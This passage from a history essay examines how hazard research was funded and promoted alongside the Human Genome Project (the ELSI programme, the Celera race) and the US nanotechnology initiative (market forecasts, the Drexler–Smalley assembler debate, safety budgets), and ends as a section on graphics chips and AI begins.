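The programme became known as ELSI, after the ethical, legal and social implications it studied. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces its share of the genome centre's budget from 3 percent at the start to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, which sponsored the project jointly with the NIH, had no similar plans until Al Gore, then a senator, pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then committed 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required the NIH by law to spend at least 5 percent of its genome budget on this research. A share fixed by law is harder to withdraw than a vendor's gift, such as Nvidia's later gift of compute for AI safety research, because the head of the programme cannot cut it when money is short.

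A fixed share also ties funding for the study of hazards to spending on the technology. ELSI's budget rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18.9 million in 2016 because spending on genome research rose, and it would have risen as fast if the hazards had turned out to be trivial.

By September 1991 the programme had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences. Its call for proposals listed nine subjects, including privacy, fairness in insurance and employment, genetic counselling, and the history of eugenics, which American states had used to justify forced sterilisation. A working group of outside experts, led by the clinical psychologist Nancy Wexler, steered the grants and set up task forces. Much of the worry concerned the "therapeutic gap", the years expected to pass between a test for an inherited disease and a treatment for it. In that time a healthy person might learn of an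 illness that no doctor could prevent, and an insurer or employer might learn of it too.

The programme had critics on opposite sides. In 1990 one senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". When Watson replied that the cat was already out of the bag, the official asked why he should put the cat on television. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group that grew out of the dispute over gene splicing, refused to apply for grants in order to keep its independence.

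Watson's own remarks supported the sceptics. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes his later comment on the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". Lori Andrews, a law professor who succeeded Wexler as chair, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had fallen out with the project's leaders by the time she published this, but her account is consistent with his other remark.

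### Studying the project without power over it

The more serious objection concerned the questions that grantees could ask. The programme assumed that sequencing the genome was worth doing, and Juengst concedes that this ruled out paying anyone to compare the project with other uses of public money. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, published a list of research priorities that did not rank the question of whether the project should go ahead at all. They did not find this surprising, since the project was the wrong body to pay for an independent verdict on itself. The philosopher Philip Kitcher was more critical. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, he argued that ELSI researchers concentrated on later social effects, did too little to steer the research, and could not analyse the project independently from inside it. The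 same article still proposes a 5 percent share for geoengineering research, provided the researchers who receive it are independent.

Disputes in 1996 showed that the working group had limited independence. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson three years earlier, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned as chair in February, complaining that Collins's centre was interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, called spending 95 percent on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences "particularly absurd" and asked, "What about 50:50?" Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission and had to accept some limits. He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then ordered an outside review, which recommended moving policy work to a committee under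 the health secretary. The remaining members resigned. Later advisory groups mostly analysed the grants and suggested priorities.

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of this. Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group that set its own agenda, or the review may have moved the group's policy work to other committees, some of which advised the health department until 2011. The work did move, but few of those committees were independent of the NIH's priorities.

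Juengst argued that ELSI was stronger for not being a commission, because scholars proposed their own subjects and other scholars judged the proposals, which left officials little say in the conclusions. Anyone who studied the setting of genome research would eventually study the project itself, and some grantees did. Stephen Hilgartner went from studying the project's impact on small laboratories to writing about how it set priorities, and Dorothy Nelkin dissected the metaphors that its scientists used to promote their work. One geneticist said after a review meeting that he had never seen another federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst thought such criticism could bring the project down, as bad press about mass screening had helped to end federal funding for genetic services in the 1970s.

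The evidence supports the first part of this defence. Grantees criticised the project, and when the NIH cancelled one conference grant, a national controversy helped to get it restored. ELSI research also improved consent forms and the rules for sharing participants' genetic data. Neither the criticism nor the research changed what the project sequenced or how fast, but a company that sold sequencing machines changed the pace in less than a year.

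### A machine maker names a date

On 9 May 1998 Perkin-Elmer (1998), a Connecticut instrument maker with annual revenues of nearly $1.4 billion, announced a new company that would substantially complete the human sequence in three years. Perkin-Elmer would own about 80 percent of the company, soon named Celera, and Craig Venter, a biologist who ran a non-profit sequencing institute, would be its president. CBS News reported that the partners put the cost at perhaps $200 million, against $3 billion for a public project that was halfway through its schedule and had decoded about 3 percent of the genome. The comparison favored the company, because the $3 billion also covered years of mapping, other organisms' genomes and the development of new technology.

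Venter planned to skip the mapping step. The public laboratories first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, then sequenced each piece. Venter's method was to break the whole genome into small fragments at once, read them, and use computers to fit the overlapping ones together. This saved labour, but human DNA contains many nearly identical stretches, which a computer can easily put in the wrong place.

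The announcement also threatened the project's rules on access. Since 1996 the public laboratories had followed the Bermuda Principles, an agreement to put new sequence into free databases every day. Celera proposed to release its data every three months. When the public side objected, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" and that Celera, as a company, did not have to release anything.

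The public project then moved its deadlines twice:

| Date of plan | Who made it | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Public project | none | 2005 |
| May 1998 | Perkin-Elmer and Venter | none | "substantially" complete in 2001 |
| September 1998 | Public project | 2001 | end of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Public project | spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |

Its leaders did not credit Celera for either change. In *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), as Collins's centre had become, attributed the new plan to a year and a half of consultation with hundreds of scientists, which would have begun about a year before Perkin-Elmer's announcement. Other evidence also suggests that an earlier finish was already in prospect. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan,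 2018) reports that John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led two of the largest public laboratories, believed in the mid-1990s that modest improvements to existing methods would allow a finish before 2005.

Celera's promise of a nearly complete sequence for 2001 probably led the Human Genome Project to produce a working draft and determined the draft's date, though the project may have been on course to finish in 2003 anyway. The draft would cover at least 90 percent of the genome, with gaps and errors left for later, and the project's leaders made it a priority only after Celera's promise. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes the draft and a request for more money as responses to the company. In March 1999 the leaders moved the draft forward by more than a year and a half, and NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* credited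 pilot projects that had cut the cost to between 20 and 30 cents a letter. Cheaper sequencing explains why the laboratories could go faster, but not why they put a rough version first. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* reported that some researchers said at the time that the race was the reason.

The new schedule required new machines. In March 1999 NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three laboratories, at the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and Baylor College of Medicine. By early May the three had ordered 162 of Perkin-Elmer's new 3700 sequencers within a month, according to Drug Discovery Online's *Human Genome Project Labs to Utilize Perkin-Elmer DNA Analyzer* (1999). Celera planned to use 300. Nycomed Amersham sold a technically similar machine for less, but BioCentury's *Chasing the sequencing dollar* (1999) found that buyers still chose Perkin-Elmer's.

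Each machine could read about 500,000 letters a day, so 162 of them could read 81 million a day, or three billion in 37 days. Reading every letter ten times, roughly what scientists need to assemble overlapping fragments reliably, would take those machines about a year and Celera's 300 machines 200 days. These figures assume that every machine ran at full speed, and a review in *Science* questioned the sequencer's efficiency, but they show why both sides could take a date of 2000 or 2001 seriously.

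Perkin-Elmer thus sold the machines to both competitors in a race it had started. The orders do not prove that the company planned this, but it certainly knew who its customers were, since its press release listed "variable government funding" among the risks to its business. In van Lente's terms, the supplier's promise had become a requirement for the public laboratories, and the supplier sold them the means of meeting it.

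The announcement did draw some official attention to the risk of people's genetic information being abused. In its *Statement by the National Institutes of Health on the Perkin-Elmer-TIGR DNA Sequencing* (1998), NIH welcomed the investment and added that faster sequencing underlined the need to protect people from such abuse. Perkin-Elmer's release did not mention the risk.

### Selling future value

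Perkin-Elmer's chairman, Tony White, promised that the new company's information would be the cornerstone of "individualized medicine", with therapies tailored to a disease in one person. The release ended with a "safe harbour" paragraph. A 1995 American law protects companies from some lawsuits over failed predictions if they label the predictions as "forward-looking statements" and warn of what could go wrong. The ten risks the company named, including competing products, lost employees and exchange rates, were all risks to its own results.

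The anthropologist Mike Fortun made such statements central to *Promising Genomics* (2008), a study of the Icelandic company deCODE. In his account, genomics companies had little to sell in their early years except promises about the future, which investors bought as shares. A forward-looking statement is useful for this because it commits the speaker to very little but still gives investors a basis for valuing the shares. Fortun argued, much as Brown did, that no clear line separates a promise from hype when someone makes it. He also argued that a science that depends on large sums of money has to make promises, and he did not conclude that the companies' promises were fraudulent.

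In the spring of 1999, Perkin-Elmer's shareholders approved separate shares for Celera and for the machine business, which had sales of $940 million in fiscal 1998. Investors could now bet on the genome without owning any part of the instrument business that was earning money from it. Other companies offered similar bets. Between October 1999 and September 2000, 46 biotechnology companies that worked on medicines went public, and 14 of them focused on genomics, according to *Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO “Class of 2000”*.

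Genomics share prices fell sharply on 14 March 2000, after a statement by two politicians and a false news report about gene patents. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) called for scientists everywhere to have free access to the raw human sequence, which was already the public project's policy. It also endorsed patents on "gene-based inventions". But after a White House briefing, MSNBC wrongly reported that the Patent Office had decided that scientists could not patent individual genes. Genomics stocks lost $10.4 billion in value that day, according to BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000). CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000) reported that the Nasdaq biotechnology index fell more than 12 percent and Celera's shares fell 25 percent, to $142. Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data* gave Celera's fall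 as 19 percent.

One analyst told Seachrist, a reporter for the trade paper BioWorld, that he was "stunned by the level of ignorance" among investors. Another thought that some investors had been looking for an excuse to sell, because the sector had been sliding since the start of the month on fears of higher interest rates. Later prices support the second analyst. On 5 April Clinton acknowledged his part in the fall and said that companies should be able to patent discoveries with specific commercial uses. BioCentury's *Clinton* (2000) reported that Celera's shares rose $41.375 that day to $115. They must have stood at about $74 the day before, roughly half their price after the initial fall, so most of the loss came in the three weeks after the statement, when technology shares in general were dropping. Bastin and Hübner's *Concentrated Announcements on Clustered Data* (2006) nevertheless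 found that the political statements had a major effect on biotechnology shares, and that some groups of companies responded much more strongly than others.

In June 2000, after weeks of secret negotiation, Collins and Venter announced their drafts together. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* called it a dead heat. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

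### Medicine in 2010

The most specific medical promise came from the public side. In a 1999 lecture printed in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Collins imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. A 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol takes genetic tests and learns that he has a raised risk of heart disease, colon cancer and lung cancer. The results prompt him to join a support group for people with similar risks and quit smoking.

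Evans, Meslin, Marteau and colleagues (2011), in *Deflating the Genomic Bubble*, cited this lecture when they asked what had become of the promised genomic medicine. Researchers had by then found many variants that affect common diseases, but each typically changed a person's risk only slightly, and combining dozens of them gave doctors little useful information. Evans and colleagues gave the example of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder that about one American in 1,000 develops. A test might move someone's risk to one in 500 or one in 2,000. A company can advertise the first result as a doubling of risk, but the patient will still almost certainly never have the disease.

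The idea that the smoker would decide to quit had no better support. Studies had found little evidence that telling people about a raised genetic risk led to lasting changes in diet or exercise. Even if it did, Evans and colleagues pointed out, as many people would learn that their risk was below average, and some of them might take this as permission to keep smoking.

They blamed the exaggeration on researchers who wanted grants and jobs, governments that treated biology as a source of economic growth, companies that sold tests directly to the public, and journalists. They also objected that money for genomics displaced behavioural and social science. Smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity cause much of the early death in rich countries, yet American federal spending on genomics far exceeded spending on those fields. All four wanted more caution about genomics, not its abandonment,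 and expected it to bring real gains over decades in diagnosing single-gene disorders and finding drug targets.

Their forecast has held up better than Collins's. In 2012 American regulators approved ivacaftor, which corrects the faulty protein in about 4 percent of people with cystic fibrosis, 23 years after researchers found the gene. A drug combination approved in 2019 suits about 90 percent of patients. In 2023 British and American regulators approved the first medicine made by CRISPR gene editing, for sickle-cell disease. Its makers chose their target partly because genome-wide studies had shown that the target controls a fetal form of haemoglobin. deCODE went bankrupt in 2009, but the drug company Amgen bought it for $415 million three years later because its genetic data helped identify drug targets. Doctors still do not routinely base the care of healthy 23-year-olds on a set of common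 risk markers.

The ethics programme had shared some of the same expectations. Its founders worried that insurers and employers would use blood tests to predict which healthy people would become ill. They were right to worry about Huntington's disease, which a single gene causes. For common diseases, the weak tests that disappointed doctors would also have told an insurer little, so part of the ethical research had addressed a predictive power that the tests lacked. Some critics of ELSI call this "ethics hype", meaning that scholars who study the implications of a technology that does not yet exist tend to exaggerate its harms. Promises about the technology had likewise guided where pig-organ regulators looked for hazards in the 1990s.

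### Money and oversight after the genome

By the end of fiscal 1999 the NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. The 5 percent rule covered only NIH grants, so genomics companies did not have to fund the study of hazards, just as the gene-splicing guidelines had not bound drug companies in 1976. The Department of Energy later closed its programme. The NIH's continues, with a budget of $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

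Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to several laws and judgments. A 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic test result alone as a pre-existing condition. ELSI findings also informed a federal committee's report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics. In 2013 the court ruled that nobody may patent naturally occurring human DNA, which made the false news report of March 2000 partly true. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, and it is hard to separate the programme's contribution from that of patients' groups and lawyers, who wanted the same things. But on discrimination, at least, the programme had funded research for years before legislators acted.

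Clinton took three weeks to reassure investors about patents after genomics shares fell, while Congress took ten years to act on the NIH's 1998 appeal for protection against genetic discrimination. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress passed in 2008, forbids health insurers and employers to use people's genetic information against them, but it does not cover life insurance.

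## Nanotechnology: a trillion-dollar forecast and the dangers left out, 2000–2015

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where familiar materials can take on new properties. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Its planners included research on ethical and societal implications from the start. In *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, Schummer (2004) thinks they had learned from the genome project and from consumers' rejection of genetically modified food. Unlike the genome project, however, they did not reserve a fixed share of the budget for this research. They also wanted to avoid any association with the danger that had first made nanotechnology famous, a machine that copies itself.

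### How the initiative won its budget

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), had promoted research on tiny particles since 1990. Roco (2007), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, recalls having ten minutes at the White House on 11 March 1999 to ask for half a billion dollars. More than two dozen other topics were competing for priority funding, but in November the budget office recommended nanotechnology as the only new research initiative for fiscal 2001. The White House sent Congress a report, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". Federal spending rose from $270 million in 2000 to $464 million in 2001 and $1.1 billion in 2005.

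Roco remembers three waves of scepticism. Critics first thought the field marginal and some of its claims pseudoscientific. Then they worried about "grey goo", the runaway spread of self-copying machines. From 2002, as more companies took part, they asked what the new materials would do to workers and the environment. Until the White House meeting, Roco and his colleagues had been advised to be cautious with the media about risks. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, still found that threats had played only a minor role in the field's expectations, though this was starting to change.

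### What the trillion dollars counted

The initiative's best-known selling point was a forecast that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion of products in 10 to 15 years. Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, based this estimate on consultations that he and his colleagues held between 1997 and 1999 with experts at large companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. He assumed that each worker would produce $500,000 a year, so the work would require two million people. He later suggested that nanotechnology might create seven million jobs in all, because each job in information technology had created 2.5 others.

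Other people soon described the estimate more boldly. According to Datamation's *Nanotechnology Congress Thinks Big About Small Tech*, a JP Morgan witness told a House hearing in 2003 that the NSF "conservatively predicts" a trillion-dollar global market for nanotechnology. The NSF's estimate was for products that nanotechnology would affect. In Scotland, ITI Techmedia's *Market Intelligence Report* said that the date had been brought forward from 2015 to 2010. This may be a misreading, because Roco (2004), in *The US National Nanotechnology Initiative after 3 years (2001–2003)*, said only that the world would reach several targets early, such as $300 billion of revenue from chips.

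Roco also wrote that the forecast surprised people until 2001 but that by 2003 companies and governments were using it as a reference for investment decisions. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) called it the standard justification in requests for funding. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act would probably have passed without the forecast, since the House first passed it by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate approved it unanimously.

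Consultancies then produced larger forecasts. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the initiative, examined one by the American firm Lux Research. Lux estimated that $158 billion of nanotechnology products were sold in 2004 and expected sales of $2.6 trillion by 2014, about 15 percent of the world's manufacturing output. But 92 percent of the 2004 total came from what Lux called established nanotechnology, such as high-strength alloys, zeolites (porous minerals used in industry) and microchips with features smaller than 100 nanometres. Emerging nanotechnology accounted for less than $13 billion. The Council's committee could not verify the basis for any of these estimates.

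Some of the revenue credited to nanotechnology came from progress already expected under Moore's Law. Chip makers had been shrinking their circuits for decades, and their roadmap would have taken them below 100 nanometres without a nanotechnology programme. Once they got there, their sales counted as nanotechnology. Intel alone reported $20 billion of such revenue in 2003.

Forecasters also counted the full price of the finished product. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes Cientifica, a British consultancy, warning that a $100 dose of a drug might contain ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. Cientifica counted the whole $100, a thousand times the value of the ingredient. Lux's method counted the full price of a car if one component contained nanoparticles. Lux expected sales of the nanomaterials themselves to reach $3.6 billion in 2010, about a quarter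 of one percent of its $1.5 trillion figure for nanotechnology's whole impact that year.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Roco, 2001 | $1 trillion within 10–15 years | Products that nanotechnology will affect |
| Lux, 2004 | $2.6 trillion in 2014 | Materials, components and finished goods |
| Cientifica, about 2007 | $1.5 trillion in 2015, or $2.95 trillion with chips | Full price of the products |
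| Lux's materials forecast, mid-2000s | $3.6 billion in 2010 | Nanomaterials alone |

Counting only sales of nanomaterials can also mislead. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* objected that these sales are only one measure of economic impact. This is a fair point, since a cheap catalyst can make an expensive process possible. The best measure would be the difference between what a product earns with its nanoscale part and what it would have earned without it, which is neither the full price of a drug nor the ten cents of material.

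Whether the forecast came true also depends on which of the two kinds of count is used. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, reports that industry surveys showed world revenue passing $1 trillion in 2013, two years early. ACerS Bulletin's *Nanotechnology market expected to reach $90.5B by 2021* valued the global market for nanotechnology products at $34.3 billion in 2015. Roco's series rises from $335 billion in 2010 to $1.19 trillion in 2013, about 53 percent a year, then grows about 14 percent a year until 2020. A change in what the surveys covered would explain this better than a three-year boom. His figure of 2.38 million workers for 2013 does not confirm the forecast of two million either, because he again divided revenue by $500,000 instead of counting workers.

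### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

K. Eric Drexler had popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s with a different meaning. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing reactive molecules precisely. In one of Drexler's examples, the number of machines doubles every thousand seconds, so one machine becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. Drexler warned that such machines threatened life on Earth and co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for them.

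Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He campaigned for the national initiative and had founded a company that made carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. In 2001 he published two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American*. A chemical reaction involves about a dozen neighbouring atoms, and Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger might not let go.

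The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, in an exchange introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to hold the molecule. Living cells show that this can work, because enzymes speed up precise reactions and ribosomes build proteins without gripping atoms one at a time.

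Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and so cannot make steel, silicon crystals, or anything unstable in water. He argued that a machine built on them would share the limits of living things, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until the right ones collide. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and positioning arms would bring the right molecules together and keep them away from others they should not react with. Two molecules held in place vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, so a machine that carried out a million steps a second would give each pair about a million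 chances to react. He expected errors to be as rare as they are in a computer's switches.

In his last letter Smalley replaced his argument about fingers with a better one. Pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but most of the time it is the wrong one. For the right reaction, the atoms must follow a particular path through many dimensions of movement, and an arm controls only a few of them. Drexler had said that engineers could choose other molecules or conditions if a reaction went wrong. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

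Smalley's argument about fingers fails because cells build molecules without them. His claim about water is too strong, since chemists had already grown silicon crystals and many other materials without it. Drexler said in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse it, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Experimenters had also begun to do simple chemistry by positioning atoms. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back.

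The short list was a more serious problem for Drexler, because a self-copying machine needs many reactions and very few mistakes. If a machine takes *N* steps to build and each step fails with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a million steps and a one-in-a-million failure rate, that is about 37 percent. Drexler proposed redundant parts that would tolerate errors, but nobody had demonstrated the set of reactions such a machine would need.

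Congress had ordered a feasibility study in the 2003 act, but it covered molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, rather than the manufacturing Drexler described. The National Research Council nevertheless considered his ideas in its 2006 review and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed that such systems might achieve. This was a much weaker conclusion than Smalley's, that assemblers were impossible, but it gave funders little reason to expect them soon, and nobody had built one by 2015.

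### Why the initiative left out the danger

Several scholars think the initiative's supporters had to separate themselves from Drexler to keep the promise he had made popular. Cynthia Selin, in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), argues that defining nanotechnology by size generated little excitement, so speculative claims gave the field its appeal and its legitimacy. Its advocates later redefined the term around present-day work so they could start delivering on those expectations. The New Atlantis (2004) similarly claimed that when members of Congress talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential, they were thinking of Drexler's molecular manufacturing, not of stain-resistant trousers.

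Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied the exchange of letters as boundary work, the effort to draw a line between real science and everything else. Drexler and Smalley were each trying to define the field in a way that would shape its future. The magazine's staff brought the two together and reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed camps. Kaplan and Radin think this influenced policy and research agendas. The format also made it hard for readers to hold the more defensible view that assemblers were a distant and uncertain possibility.

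Smalley gave critics good reason to suspect a motive, because he believed that speculation about danger threatened public support for nanotechnology. He had called Drexler's scenario a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away from the field, and he ended the exchange by accusing Drexler of frightening children. Drexler was promoting research too. He argued that the danger of abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue research vigorously, and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament.

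Defenders of the initiative reply that it left out the danger because the chemistry behind assemblers was wrong, and that a sensible agency does not spend money guarding against machines that cannot exist. A bad motive would not weaken Smalley's chemical argument either. The last version of that argument was strong enough to justify giving assemblers a low priority, and he acknowledged that nanotechnology carried real risks.

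But the order of events suggests that chemistry was not the whole explanation. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in 2003. That December, *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a post on the nanotechnology business blog Nanobot, complained that the government had created a centre for ethical debate after deciding that molecular manufacturing was impossible and unworthy of study. The National Research Council published its more uncertain judgement in 2006.

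The initiative's leaders also applied a looser standard to distant benefits. In the article describing the forecast's success, Roco thought it conceivable that early detection and treatment would totally eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He had no demonstrated method for that either. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found this pattern in nanotechnology enthusiasts' rhetoric, which described the field as both revolutionary and a continuation of familiar science. Arie Rip, van Lente's former co-author, had noticed that people used the revolutionary description for promises and the familiar one for risks. The weak chemistry was a reason to doubt assemblers, but the wish to protect funding better explains why the leaders judged distant dangers more strictly than distant cures.

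### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

Some philosophers wanted less talk of distant dangers for a different reason. Alfred Nordmann, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the case in *If and Then* (2007). He was criticising ethicists who wrote about immortality, enhanced brains and other things that nanotechnology might one day make possible. His argument has four premises:

1. Speculative ethicists reason in the form "if this technology becomes possible, then we will face this grave question".
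2. They go on to treat the grave question as urgent, and so forget the "if". An improbable future then looks like something that is on its way.
3. Ethical concern is scarce, because philosophers, officials and the public can think about only so many problems.
4. Concern spent on incredible futures is therefore lost to the technologies that laboratories are developing now.

He concluded that ethicists should start from actual research. He also thought that debating extravagant claims made them more credible and so helped their promoters. *Nanoethics as a Discipline*, in The New Atlantis, similarly objected that nanoethics dealt largely with technologies that might prove impossible, whereas bioethics had dealt with existing medicine. Critics of AI companies later made much the same complaint about talk of human extinction.

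Ethicists can avoid the mistake that the second premise describes by keeping the "if" and asking how likely a future is and how bad it would be. A small chance of very great harm may still deserve some attention. Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at Oxford, replied similarly to Nordmann in 2008. She accepted that resources are limited but argued that people should spend them where they matter most, which is not always on the most probable developments. Thinking about remote futures can also help people decide which ones to avoid. Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, suggested in 2010 that speculative nanoethics had value as exploratory philosophy, even if it gave officials little guidance.

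Rip agreed with much of Nordmann's complaint, and the two wrote a joint article in 2009 about the gap between ethical debate and actual research. But Rip still wanted to discuss the future. He built scenarios from what researchers, companies and regulators were already doing, and used them to show these groups where different choices might lead. This works well for a new coating or drug, but less well for a danger like Drexler's, because there may be no laboratory or company from which to start the scenario. The disagreement between Nordmann and Roache therefore depends mostly on whether society would still have time to respond after such a danger had become credible. Nordmann's advice is good if warnings come early enough, but risky if a technology spreads as fast as its makers hope.

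Nordmann's last premise, that concern about a distant danger uses up the concern available for a near one, can also be checked against events. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, warned that molecular manufacturing posed enormous risks and that the environmental effects of existing nanomaterials were unknown. That spring, British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about grey goo. In June the British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their report, published in 2004, gave little weight to self-copying machines and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances. In this case, the far-fetched fear seems to have drawn attention to the ordinary hazard, although the government may have wanted a study anyway.

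### Money and oversight during the initiative

Roco was a civil servant seeking public money and had no product to sell, but his estimates came from company experts. Others involved did have products, with Lux and Cientifica selling reports and Smalley's company selling nanotubes. When Lux later published another report on the market, the NSF offered journalists interviews with Roco about its importance, according to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience* (Jones, 2011), a physicist's account, concludes that nanotechnology was less a new scientific field than a theme of science policy. By 2023 the initiative had spent about $40 billion.

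Before 2005 the initiative's managers published no safety figure comparable with later ones. Roco (2003), in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, put research with educational and societal implications at about $30 million a year, roughly 4 percent of the budget, but that figure includes education. From fiscal 2005 the initiative's budget supplements gave figures for research on environmental, health and safety risks. The table compares those figures with the budgets of the two agencies most concerned with hazards, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The totals and agency budgets come from Roco's 2007 history, and those for the last two years were still estimates.

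| Fiscal year | Whole initiative | Reported safety research | EPA and NIOSH together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $1,200 million | $35 million (2.9%) | $10 million (0.8%) |
| 2006 | $1,351 million | $38 million (2.8%) | $9 million (0.7%) |
| 2007 | $1,425 million | $48 million (3.4%) | $15 million (1.1%) |
| 2008 | $1,549 million | $68 million (4.4%) | $19 million (1.2%) |

By 2010 the reported share was close to 5 percent, but even these figures were too high. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the 119 projects behind the 2006 figure and found that about a fifth were not mainly about risk. Some of that fifth explored ways to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

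In December 2008 the National Research Council reported that the initiative's safety research plan lacked the basic elements of a strategy. The plan had no clear goals, no account of how researchers would reach them and no one accountable for the result. In 2012 a Council committee added that the people managing the promotion of nanotechnology should not also have authority over research into its hazards. The genome project had faced the same difficulty when its director overruled its ethics advisers.

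Congress did little to correct this. Safety advocates asked it to reserve 10 percent of the nanotechnology budget for risk research, but it never set a fixed share. The act's spending authorisations ended with fiscal 2008, and bills to renew the act failed in three later Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Agencies still received money through annual budgets.

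Many promoters had meanwhile turned to graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists in Manchester isolated in 2004. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, traced the excitement through scientific articles, policy plans and market forecasts. They describe it as a wave that moves between these settings, not only as a cycle that rises and falls over time. This matters to anyone who waits for hype to fade before examining hazards, because scientists may have become cautious while officials are just starting to spend. In 2013 the European Union committed itself to a ten-year, €1 billion graphene programme that included research on health and the environment. The annual number of papers on graphene did not peak until 2020, at about 38,000.

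American and European regulators acted mainly on materials companies were already making. In 2004 two research groups reported that carbon nanotubes damaged the lungs of rats and mice, and in 2008 another found that long nanotubes caused inflammation in mice much as asbestos does. That year the EPA announced that it would treat carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, so manufacturers had to notify it before making them. In 2009 the European Union passed a law requiring cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials on their packaging. In 2013 NIOSH recommended that workers breathe air containing no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre, but employers did not have to comply.

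## Graphics chips and the AI research agenda, 2006–2022

In the mid-2000s, heat began to limit how fast a single processor could run, so chip makers started putting several processors on one piece of silicon. Nvidia, a Californian company, already made chips with many processors, called graphics processing units (GPUs), for video games. A GPU calculates the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Since one pixel seldom depends on the next, the chip can divide the work among many small processors. Nvidia had not designed these chips for AI, and it did not mention AI when it first offered them for other uses.

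### Selling graphics chips to scientists

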